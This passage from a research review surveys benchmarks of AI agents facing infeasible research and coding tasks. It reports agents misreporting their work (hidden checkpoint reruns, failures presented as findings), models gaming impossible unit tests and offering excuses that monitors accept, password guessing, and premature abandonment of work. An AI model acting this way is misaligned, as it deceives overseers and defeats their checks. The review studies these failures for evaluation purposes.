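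The agents' transcripts show that both recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little. They barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the mechanisms. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

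The reruns suggest that the agents had run out of promising ideas or were prioritizing the score over the method, since an agent that still expected to find a better method would have spent those GPU-hours looking for it. Either way, the task gave them no incentive to report failure, because an honest account of ten failed ideas would have scored about zero.

### When the agent already knows the answer

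Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The guarantee of feasibility was much stronger than usual for these models because they could recall that a solution existed and roughly what it was. Astra got the highest score in the study with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never named SDPO in its account of the work.

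Fable 5.1 also began to implement SDPO, but after several negative experiments it gave up and submitted something else. It seems to have given up too early, but Owen and Bye could recognise this only because they knew from the original paper that the method worked. If nobody had tested the idea before, the decision to move on would probably have looked sensible from the agent's logs.

It may even have been a sensible decision, given what the agent knew. Suppose Fable 5.1 was 90% sure at the start that SDPO would help in this setup, and each attempt at a working SDPO had an independent 50% chance of failing because of a bug or a bad setting. After three failures, the chance that SDPO would help is

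$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5^3}{0.9 \times 0.5^3 + 0.1} \approx 53\%$$

and after five failures it is about 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a few faulty experiments can overturn a well-founded belief. A guarantee that SDPO works in this setup would have kept the figure at 100%. Remembering a paper is weaker than that, because a published method may not carry over to new code and data.

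Epoch then gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but the model's score was still lower than the paper's. InnovationEval has compared agents with only one human method so far, so the percentages could be quite different with another.

### Station and the rule against changing direction

In a rediscovery task, an agent receives a paper's research question but not its findings, and the score is the share of those findings that the agent recovers. Du and Chung (2026) built three such tasks in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* to test Station, an environment in which six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent receives one update and gives one response.

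The tasks come from papers on whether a puzzle-playing AI forms plans, whether a language model's outputs have a simple mathematical structure, and how recurrent neural networks (which process data in sequence) store information about time. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings. They also gave the same questions and a similar amount of experiment time to OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates work to others, and to AI Scientist-v2, which they ran with three different models.

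| Task | Findings | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-playing AI | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure of language-model outputs | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Time in recurrent networks | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

An AI grader judged which findings each report had recovered, and it largely agreed with an expert who didn't know which system had written the report. Chung also co-wrote the paper behind the planning task, where Station did best, so that result warrants some caution. But the other systems had the same question and materials and recovered little.

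Two features of Station encourage agents to stick with a research direction. A supervising agent requires each of the others to propose a direction and commit to it for a fixed number of ticks. It lets them change direction only in exceptional cases, such as when an essential software package is missing. Every 50 ticks, the agents also pause to assess themselves, with prompts about the importance of their work and the risk of moving on too soon. Du and Chung added these features because agents tend to drift towards easier questions and then justify them as important.

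In three runs of the planning task with both features removed, agents recovered 57.9% of the findings instead of 75.8%, a drop of about two findings out of 11. The average project lasted 55.5 ticks instead of 67.0. The biggest losses were among findings that build on earlier ones. Agents had to identify the signals inside the puzzle-playing AI that represent its plans, and then change those signals to see whether its behaviour changed. Without the two features, they tended to stop after identifying the signals.

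The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the commitment rule from that of periodic reflection, which can also lead an agent to change course. In one case, reflection led an agent to switch from studying how the puzzle-playing AI represents walls to studying movable boxes, which had more to do with planning. Most of Station's lead must come from something else, since even the reduced version recovered three times as many findings as the best competitor on that task.

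### When commitment pays

A rule against changing direction is more attractive when findings are guaranteed to exist. A simple model shows why. A full project takes 60 ticks and produces a finding if the direction contains one. After 20 ticks, a discouraging result appears in 30% of directions that contain a finding and 90% of those that don't. A committed agent finishes every project, while a flexible agent drops a project after a discouraging result and immediately starts another.

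If a share q of directions contains a finding, the committed agent makes q/60 findings per tick in the long run. The flexible agent keeps 70% of the good projects, and its average project takes 24 + 24q ticks, so it makes 0.7q/(24 + 24q) findings per tick. The two agents' rates are equal when q = 75%.

| Share of directions with a finding | Findings per 300 ticks, committed | Findings per 300 ticks, flexible |
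|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Persisting with a direction helps at the top of the table because discouraging results there are mostly misleading. At 20% they are mostly correct, and an agent that ignores them spends most of its time on directions that don't work.

Station's tasks are probably nearer the top of this table than ordinary research is. Each question had already led to a paper with about ten findings, chosen for a talk at a leading conference. An agent could still choose a direction that contains none of those findings. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. But the scoring also favors commitment, because a report gets credit for matching the hidden findings and none for showing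 that some other plausible effect is absent.

Du and Chung also ran Station on two questions without a hidden paper, and its agents did make discoveries. Studying how one language model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, the agents reported a pattern that human researchers reported independently, then found a way to restore the transfer where it had failed. Du and Chung picked out promising results by hand, so these cases show that discoveries are possible but not how often they happen. They tested removing the two features only on the planning task. Repeating that comparison on questions without a known answer, and counting the directions that produced nothing as well as the discoveries, would be a much better test of whether the commitment rule is good research practice.

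### Judgement without fast feedback

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those measurements on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

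The update also covers work where nobody can check success automatically. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of progress. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. The trend is hard to estimate because there are only a few tasks of this kind.

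METR's result mainly concerns feedback, rather than whether agents depend on the feasibility guarantee. Designing a useful evaluation is certainly feasible, since METR's staff do it as part of their work, but the model has no quick way to find out whether its design is any good. With open mathematical conjectures, a proof can be checked, but nobody can promise beforehand that there is one to find. AI has nevertheless solved major problems of this kind. Benchmarks usually offer both a guarantee and fast feedback, which makes it easy to credit one with the effect of the other.

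*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work. The best models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to its employees, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Epoch's staff do these tasks regularly, so the weak results again occurred on feasible work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If the agent had been given a guarantee that those models could answer, the empty responses would have been evidence of a mistake in the setup.

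### Does the guarantee inflate scores?

If an agent succeeds on a share s of benchmark tasks, all of which are solvable, and only a share f of real projects are solvable, it will succeed on about fs of real projects. If f were 30%, ResearchGym's one success in 15 would become one in 50. A benchmark score therefore overstates the chance that an agent will succeed on the next research idea, even if the agent behaves the same way in both settings.

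*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) points to a much larger gap between tests and practice. It compares task lengths estimated from METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Feasibility probably explains little of this gap, since employees presumably give AI mostly work they expect to be possible. Real tasks also come with vaguer instructions, more background to absorb and no automatic grader, any of which could lower performance.

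One objection is that agents fail at execution, so a guarantee that a right method exists makes little difference. Owen and Bye draw a similar conclusion from the models that knew about SDPO and still couldn't match it. InnovatorBench also supports the objection, since Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell when it received the paper's method at the start.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is the ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that implements a model's research ideas and tests them on GPUs. The system could implement a large share of the ideas, but they were often plausible but ineffective. In the two projects of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the engineering also went better than the research. The disagreement may be partly about what execution means. Turning an idea into code that runs is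 easier than adjusting it until it produces the gain its inventors reported, and SDPO required that adjustment.

The argument from execution also leaves out how an agent's reliability affects the usefulness of a guarantee. If an agent's experiments are reliable, a failed trial is strong evidence against the idea, and the guarantee adds little. An agent whose experiments are unreliable, as Fable 5.1's were, can't tell a bad idea from a bad implementation, and the guarantee gives it the information it lacks. So weak execution limits how often an agent succeeds, but it also makes a guarantee more useful to any agent that knows how to use one. The one-sentence experiment would measure whether current agents know how.

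### Human baselines

Another defence of these benchmarks is that the guarantee of feasibility raises human scores as well as agents' scores. Many evaluations compare agents with people on the same tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), for example, had agents develop training methods to reduce failures such as deception and flattery, and gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to work on the same benchmarks. If both groups face tasks that are more tractable than real projects, the comparison may still be fair.

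Suppose people succeed on a share h of solvable tasks and agents on a share s. If a share f of real projects is solvable, their success rates on real projects are about fh and fs. The ratio between the two rates is then the same in both settings, provided that people and agents each work the same way in both.

The argument that the guarantee cancels out when people and agents are compared fails for resources spent, because it leaves out infeasible projects. In the stopping model, a researcher who stops at the best time and an agent that never stops look equally good on solvable tasks, but when only 30% of projects are feasible, the researcher makes a small gain and the agent a large loss. The guarantee affected both equally on the benchmark but hid the most important difference between them. It cancels out only if people and agents are equally good at leaving infeasible projects, which a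 benchmark of solvable tasks can't establish.

A researcher who is used to dropping ideas after a disappointing day may also give up on a benchmark task, unless told that it is solvable. An agent trained to keep going would then benefit more than the researcher from the guarantee that every task is solvable.

Human baselines also depend on how evaluators treat failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR's original analysis took the human time for a task from successful attempts only. Suppose two people each finish a task in four hours and a third fails after six. The average successful time is four hours, but the group spent 14 hours on two successes, or seven hours for each. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' estimated task lengths by 28–47% and changed the doubling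 time by less than 10%. Leaving those attempts out had therefore made people look faster and the models look weaker, so a human baseline can't be assumed to favor the agents. It also excluded the attempts in which people gave up, which would have been the most useful ones for comparing how people and agents stop.

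## Whether agents notice that a task cannot be done

Several teams have changed solvable tasks so that no valid solution remains, to test whether agents also persist when success is impossible. The right response to an infeasible task is to say that it can't be done.

An agent given an impossible task may miss the obstacle, notice it and continue anyway, or knowingly present unfinished work as finished. These failures need different remedies, since teaching an agent to check more carefully won't help if it already knows about the obstacle and works around it. They can also look alike, because an agent that wrongly reports success may be hiding the failure or may be mistaken.

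### Missing the obstacle

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built FeasiGen, a program that makes tasks infeasible by removing the tools they depend on. It starts with tasks from four public collections in which an agent can act only by calling tools from a fixed list, such as a product search or a payment service. Three strong models attempt each task, and FeasiGen records the tools that each successful run used. It then removes every tool that all the runs have in common:

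$$T' = T \setminus (S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3)$$

Here T is the original list and $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the sets of tools the three models used. If one model booked a flight with the search, calendar and payment tools and the other two used only search and payment, FeasiGen would remove search and payment and keep the calendar tool.

The overlap shows that three models relied on a tool, but the task might still be possible without it. Two annotators therefore independently checked 283 of the 1,036 altered tasks for any remaining tool that could do the job. They agreed on all but 12, settled those by discussion, and confirmed that 268 tasks (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, another tool could replace the missing one. For example, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary from one task but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In another two of the 15, the user's request already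 contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up.

Cheng and colleagues told every model to check whether the task was feasible before starting. If a required tool was missing, the model had to reply with the word STOP and was not allowed to fill the gap from its own knowledge. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model did not stop. Six of the nine models show the range:

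| Model | Success on original tasks | False continue rate | Tokens used when it stops | Tokens used when it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

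Even the best model continued on almost a quarter of the infeasible tasks, despite an explicit instruction to check. The two models that stopped most reliably also had the lowest success on the original tasks. They may stop more often in general, including on some tasks they could have solved.

The false continue rate combines two of the failures. A model that answers without calling any tools, instead of stopping, counts as having continued. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 such cases by hand and found that 91 contained a final answer produced without any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public collections. A model that answers from memory has broken the rule, but it may have known that the tool was missing.

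Dividing the work between two models, one that plans the task and lists the capabilities it needs and another that carries out the plan, made a large difference. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% as the planner for GPT-OSS-120B. Changing the planner affected the rate much more than changing the model that carried out the plan. This suggests that many of the single-model failures happened because the model began work without comparing the task with its tools. However, Cheng and colleagues ran these pairs only on infeasible tasks, where a planner that always replied STOP would have scored a perfect 0%, so it is unknown how many solvable tasks the pairs would abandon.

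In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what an agent does when the obstacle is visible on its screen. They ran agents in simulated workplace software and looked for moments when the agent had enough information to tell that a request was impossible. They saved everything the agent had seen up to that point, then had other models choose the next action from that record.

In one case, the user asked for a list of incidents sorted by "Company eye", a random phrase that matches no column. An agent built on GPT-4o selected the "Company" column and carried on, although it had a command for reporting an infeasible request. In another, the user asked for six laptops with a configuration option that doesn't exist. The agent set the quantity and moved to place the order without mentioning the option. Zhang and colleagues found that in most cases like this, the agent's reasoning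 gave no indication that it was skipping a step.

A judge model sorted the responses into those that reported the problem, those that hesitated (for example, by scrolling further down the page) and those that acted as if the request were possible. Excluding two models with incomplete results, the share in the last group ranged from 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 65% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 46%. Hesitation scores half as much as a clear report, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score implies that it reported the problem about 13% of the time and hesitated about 41% of the time.

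These are rough figures for old models. The judge agreed with human labels on only about three-quarters of a sample, and Zhang and colleagues hand-picked decision points that were likely to cause problems. The hesitant responses are still interesting because many of those agents had noticed that something was missing but had not yet reported it. On a real web page, scrolling once more before giving up is often sensible.

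### Continuing past a known obstacle

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes coding tasks impossible by changing their unit tests, the small programs that check whether code gives the expected results. For example, if the specification says that a function must return 4 when its input is 2, the one-off version changes the test to require 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second that requires 5, so the function would have to return both values for the same input. Code that follows the specification fails in either version, so any code that passes violates the specification.

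An AI model wrote the changes to the tests, so some could have been faulty. For the 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests against the original human fix and an empty submission, both of which should fail. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes for which either submission passed. They could not run this check on the 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, because those had no standard solutions.

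Agents in the main experiments had instructions to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, nevertheless cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%. GPT-4.1, a weaker model, cheated in only 13 runs on the conflicting tasks across two set-ups. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

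Part of this trend may reflect skill at cheating rather than willingness to cheat. An attempt counts as cheating only if it passes, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. The cheating rate also leaves out agents that keep looking for a legitimate solution until their attempts run out. The 46% of GPT-5's runs on the conflicting tasks that didn't count as cheating could include some of these, along with runs in which it reported the contradiction.

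Some of the methods make little sense unless the agent had noticed that the tests conflicted. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how often a function had run and gave a different answer the second time. Editing the test file, which the instructions forbade, is more ambiguous because the agent might have believed it was correcting a mistake.

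Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, a similar change in wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a human worked better there. In the standard set-up, an agent whose submission failed received feedback and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. With the option to flag, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly. The option gave these models no extra information about the code, so they could evidently already recognise most of the contradictions.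 The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, so the option does not solve the problem for every model.

### Disguising the failure

An agent that gets past an obstacle illegitimately may also describe the result as legitimate. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool use new setting names in place of outdated ones, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the agent invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

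That kind of explanation makes cheating hard to catch. Monitors built on Claude models detected 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. More would probably go unnoticed in an ordinary project, which has no altered test to prove the violation.

Developers now test more directly whether models disguise failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' testing published in June, describes an experiment in which a model must summarise a record of coding work that contains clear signs of failure, such as failing tests. Anthropic chose records in which the model that did the work had misled the user, which makes the test harder than average. Because the failures are plain to see, a model that omits them from its summary has probably noticed them. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives the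 rate of dishonest summaries as 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports how often a model's final account of a training task clearly contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate fell from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases. Anthropic also says its records are shorter than those of similar failures in real use. The improvement is still large, and other evidence supports it.

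### Newer models on impossible tasks

The ImpossibleBench and MIRAGE-Bench figures are now history, as they describe models from 2025 and earlier. Anthropic has since run its own tests with impossible coding tasks. The notes *Reward Hacking* summarise the results for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and All Things How reports those for Opus 4.7:

| Model | Cheating rate, ordinary prompt | Cheating rate, prompt against cheating |
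|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

These tasks differ from ImpossibleBench's, so the two sets of rates can't be compared directly. All the values in the table are multiples of 2.5%, so they could come from as few as 40 runs. If so, a gap like the one between 37.5% and 45% could easily be chance. The 2026 models still cheated often under an ordinary prompt, and the instruction against cheating made much more difference to Opus 4.7 than to Opus 4.6.

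Models did better when they only had to admit that something was missing. In a test described in Anthropic's June system card, 500 prompts ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool to do so. Claude Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result 87% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 95% of the time. When the prompt referred to something absent, such as a missing attachment, Mythos 5 scored 82%, compared with 94% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic links this to a greater tendency to attempt an answer, which also helped Mythos 5 on factual questions. So a newer, more capable model can be worse at recognising that it lacks what it needs.

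The September card also shows how training can cause the problem. A small fraction of the computer-use tasks in the model's training opened on a login screen without supplying login details. The agent should have reported that it had no legitimate way in, but training rewarded attempts to get past the screen. Anthropic then built a separate test of the same situation, using software environments that had not shown the fault. Every Claude model in the comparison tried to find a way in on every task. Anthropic has removed the affected environments from later training runs.

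This is more direct support for the earlier argument that reinforcement learning favors persistence. These tasks could not be done by legitimate means, but improper attempts could succeed, and training reinforced them. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its main behavioural audit, saying that models sometimes look for holes in their restricted environment when they can't finish a task within it.

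### From missing tools to failed experiments

An agent can spot a missing tool in one step by comparing what the task requires with the list of tools it has. Infeasibility in research is seldom this easy to detect. If a project has a 50% chance of being feasible and, when feasible, succeeds at the rate of 0.1 a day used in the stopping model, the chance that it is feasible falls to 47.5% after one day without success, 27% after ten days and 5% after 30. Because no single result reveals the obstacle, the agent has to add up weak evidence, and it may be bad at this even if it reads every tool list correctly.

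A good score on FeasiGen is therefore only weak evidence that an agent would recognise a hopeless research project. A bad score may be more informative, since an agent that overlooks an obstacle stated in its instructions is unlikely to infer one from weeks of ambiguous results. The exception is a bad score that results from the agent answering from memory, which it could not do in a project whose answer nobody knows.

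In these benchmarks, performance seems to worsen as tasks become more like real work. In FeasiGen, most models had their highest false continue rate on τ-bench, where agents deal with simulated airline and retail customers over several turns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate there reached 99%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer chains of dependent steps make a missing capability harder to notice. The strict prompt that almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short programming puzzles had only a modest effect on large codebases. Research projects are longer still, but the trend may not continue because these tasks also differ in other ways.

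Continuing past a known obstacle and disguising a failure may carry over to research more easily, because they depend more on how an agent responds to a problem than on how it learns of it. InnovationEval's agents did something similar when they played down reruns or left them out of their reports. But such behaviour is harder to prove in research. A pass on ImpossibleBench is always illegitimate, while a small gain in a model's accuracy could be real, or it could come from chance or leaked test data, and an agent that reports it as a discovery can sincerely believe it is one.

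A report that a task is infeasible is also harder to check in research. Anyone can confirm in seconds that a payment tool is missing, but confirming that a training method can't work takes experiments. An agent could learn to claim infeasibility whenever a project becomes difficult. Benchmark designers can catch this by including the original, solvable version of the task. In actual research, a wrong claim may end a project that would have worked, and nobody may find out.

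## Whether agents stop when the evidence says to stop

Noticing that a task cannot be done is only useful if the agent then stops. Continuing after the evidence shows that success is too unlikely to justify more effort is called futile continuation. The opposite mistake, premature abandonment, is giving up an approach that would have worked and was still worth the effort. To tell either mistake from good judgement, an evaluator has to know when the agent had enough evidence to justify stopping, which a final score doesn't show.

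### When an agent has seen enough

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, identify the point in software repair when the evidence shows an agent should stop. They introduced faults into the environment around the code in 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks. In one version, the folder that contains the bug belongs to the system administrator, so the agent can't edit it without outside help.

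Each fault has a card, which the agent never sees, listing the observations that establish what is wrong. For the locked folder, the agent must have had an edit refused and must have either checked who owns the folder or been refused when it tried to change the permissions. A program compares every step of a run with the card and marks the first step at which the agent has seen everything required. The marked step varies from run to run because agents investigate in different ways. From that step on, the agent has good reason to ask for help, though the evidence doesn't prove that a repair is impossible.

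Six of the faults are persistent barriers, which last until somebody outside fixes them, and two are temporary. In one of the temporary faults, the agent's workspace rejects two commands and then recovers. A permanently failed workspace gives the same error message, so its card requires three failures in a row. An agent will therefore fail the temporary cases if it quits at the first error, and waste effort on the persistent ones if it never quits.

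Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps. In 98.6% of runs on persistent barriers, they collected enough evidence to justify stopping, after about 7.5 steps on average, but they then made about 39 more tool calls. Every unsafe request detected on these barriers came after the agent had collected that evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18% of its runs, mostly by guessing passwords.

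### A way to hand the task back

Chen and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and fault twice, once with and once without a tool for handing the task to a human. Agents that had the tool were instructed to use it for persistent faults. Across 4,344 pairs with persistent barriers, the share of runs that ended within ten steps of sufficient evidence was 20.1% without the tool and 45.3% with it. The share that hit the step limit was 33.5% without the tool and 6.6% with it.

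The tool gave the agent no new information about the fault. Agents without it could also end a run honestly, by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. The tool's main effect was probably to make asking for help an acceptable way to finish, much like the option to flag a task in ImpossibleBench. The experiment doesn't separate the tool's effect from that of the instruction that came with it.

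Models responded very differently to the tool. Kimi K2.5 hit the limit in 87% of runs without the tool and 14% with it, while Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only a fifth of its runs. For the Qwen model, the team added a monitor that detected known patterns in the evidence and sent a reminder listing that evidence. In a separate experiment on new tasks, the monitor raised the share of runs with a help request from 16% to 43%. A script then repaired the environment after each request, and the share of tasks the model eventually solved rose from 8% to 22%. The reminder listed only errors and commands already in the agent's history, so the model had the evidence but had not acted on it.

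The handoff tool also caused some agents to give up too early. In 816 runs where the workspace failed temporarily, agents with the tool handed the task over ten times without having changed any code, nine of them in runs of GPT-5.6 Terra. All ten runs failed. In 14 comparable runs, Terra or Kimi carried on after the same kind of error. All 14 produced a repair, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. Average success on temporary faults fell by no more than one percentage point overall, which could be chance. But these faults cleared after one or two failed commands. A research idea can take weeks to recover, so telling a temporary setback from a permanent one would be much harder.

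The tool made almost no difference when the reported bug had already been fixed. The agent should have said so and left the code alone, but it responded acceptably in only 10.7% of runs without the tool and 11.5% with it. This case is closer to a negative result in research than a locked folder is, because the agent can do its work but there is nothing to find.

### Judging a result and acting on it

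Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separate what agents think of their evidence from what they do about it. Their agents answer factual questions with a search tool and have eight actions per question. In some runs the tool has failed, and every search returns an unrelated paragraph. The agent can keep searching or answer from memory. Stopping here means giving up on the tool but still answering the question, so it resembles dropping one approach within a project.

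To learn what an agent thought of a result, the team asked a copy of the conversation to judge it in one word, useful or useless. The original agent never saw the question, so it couldn't affect the run. Every model whose judgements the team recorded called the failed tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the team forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

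Counting how often agents stop after long runs of failures can be misleading. An agent that always stops at the sixth step would appear to respond to failure, because by then it has usually seen more of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare decisions made at the same step:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results judged useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest judged useless, an earlier one useful})$$

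An agent that stops by the clock has a Δ of zero, and one that stops because useless results have piled up has a positive Δ. A negative value means that the agent answers more often when it has found something useful earlier. That can be reasonable, but it shows no tendency to leave a failing tool. The team then gave the agents various kinds of help:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
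|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Budget stated | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stopping rule stated | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Stopping rule enforced | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but often too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. When told their budget, the three smaller models mostly answered on their last action, and when the budget was doubled, they waited until the new last action. Writing the stopping rule into the instructions worked only partly, and only for two of the four models.

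Larger models did somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

### A rule that counts failures

The enforced rule takes the decision to stop away from the agent. Once the program that runs the agent has judged five results in a row useless, it removes every option except answering.

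The positive values in the table's last row result from the design, because the program decides when to stop. The increase in success rate is more informative. It averaged 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points across six patterns of tool failure for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The stopping point also stayed the same when the budget doubled.

The number five suits this experiment because a tool that recovers does so after at most three failures. When recovery came later, the rule could make the agent give up just before it. The rule also makes the agent answer from memory, which may be out of date or wrong.

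Research would need a higher limit on failures because good ideas fail more often than good search tools. If a tool has a 50% chance of working, and a working tool returns a useless result 40% of the time, then after five useless results in a row the chance that it works is about 1%. If a research idea also has a 50% chance of being good, but even a good idea fails in 90% of experiments, then after five failures the chance that it is good is still 37%. It takes about 44 failures to bring that chance down to 1%. In Karpathy's autoresearch run, where about 3% of edits helped, a limit of five failures would probably have ended a productive project almost at once.

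### Permission to stop an analysis

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should during data analysis. It is named after a method for improving industrial processes in five stages: define, measure, analyze, improve and control. Its 97 tasks give agents factory and other business data to analyse in stages, and some analyses are valid only if an earlier check passes. For example, an agent shouldn't calculate how well a machine can meet its specifications if the machine's output is unstable.

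At 40 points in these projects, the benchmark pairs matching datasets that call for opposite decisions. In a GO case, a check passes and the agent should continue. In a NO-GO case, the check fails and the agent should stop or take another route. An agent that always continues or always stops therefore gets one case in each pair wrong. Thirteen models chose correctly in 92% of the matched GO cases and 19% of the NO-GO cases.

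Some of the NO-GO errors came from faulty calculations, but many did not. In 272 NO-GO decisions, the agent reported a check result that the grader confirmed was correct, but the agent made the correct decision in only 71 of them. In 174 of the other 201, the failed check appears in the agent's record before the analysis that the check ruled out.

The grader counts the forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of NO-GO cases. This figure is a better guide to the harm done, because an agent that calculates an invalid number and then discards it has mostly wasted time.

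Peng and colleagues also ran every task with instructions that accepted justified termination as completion and gave no credit for invalid continuation. The results for five of the models show how much the effect varied:

| Model | NO-GO, original | NO-GO, with permission | GO, original | GO, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
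| Kimi K3 | 17% | 27% | 82% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 25% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |

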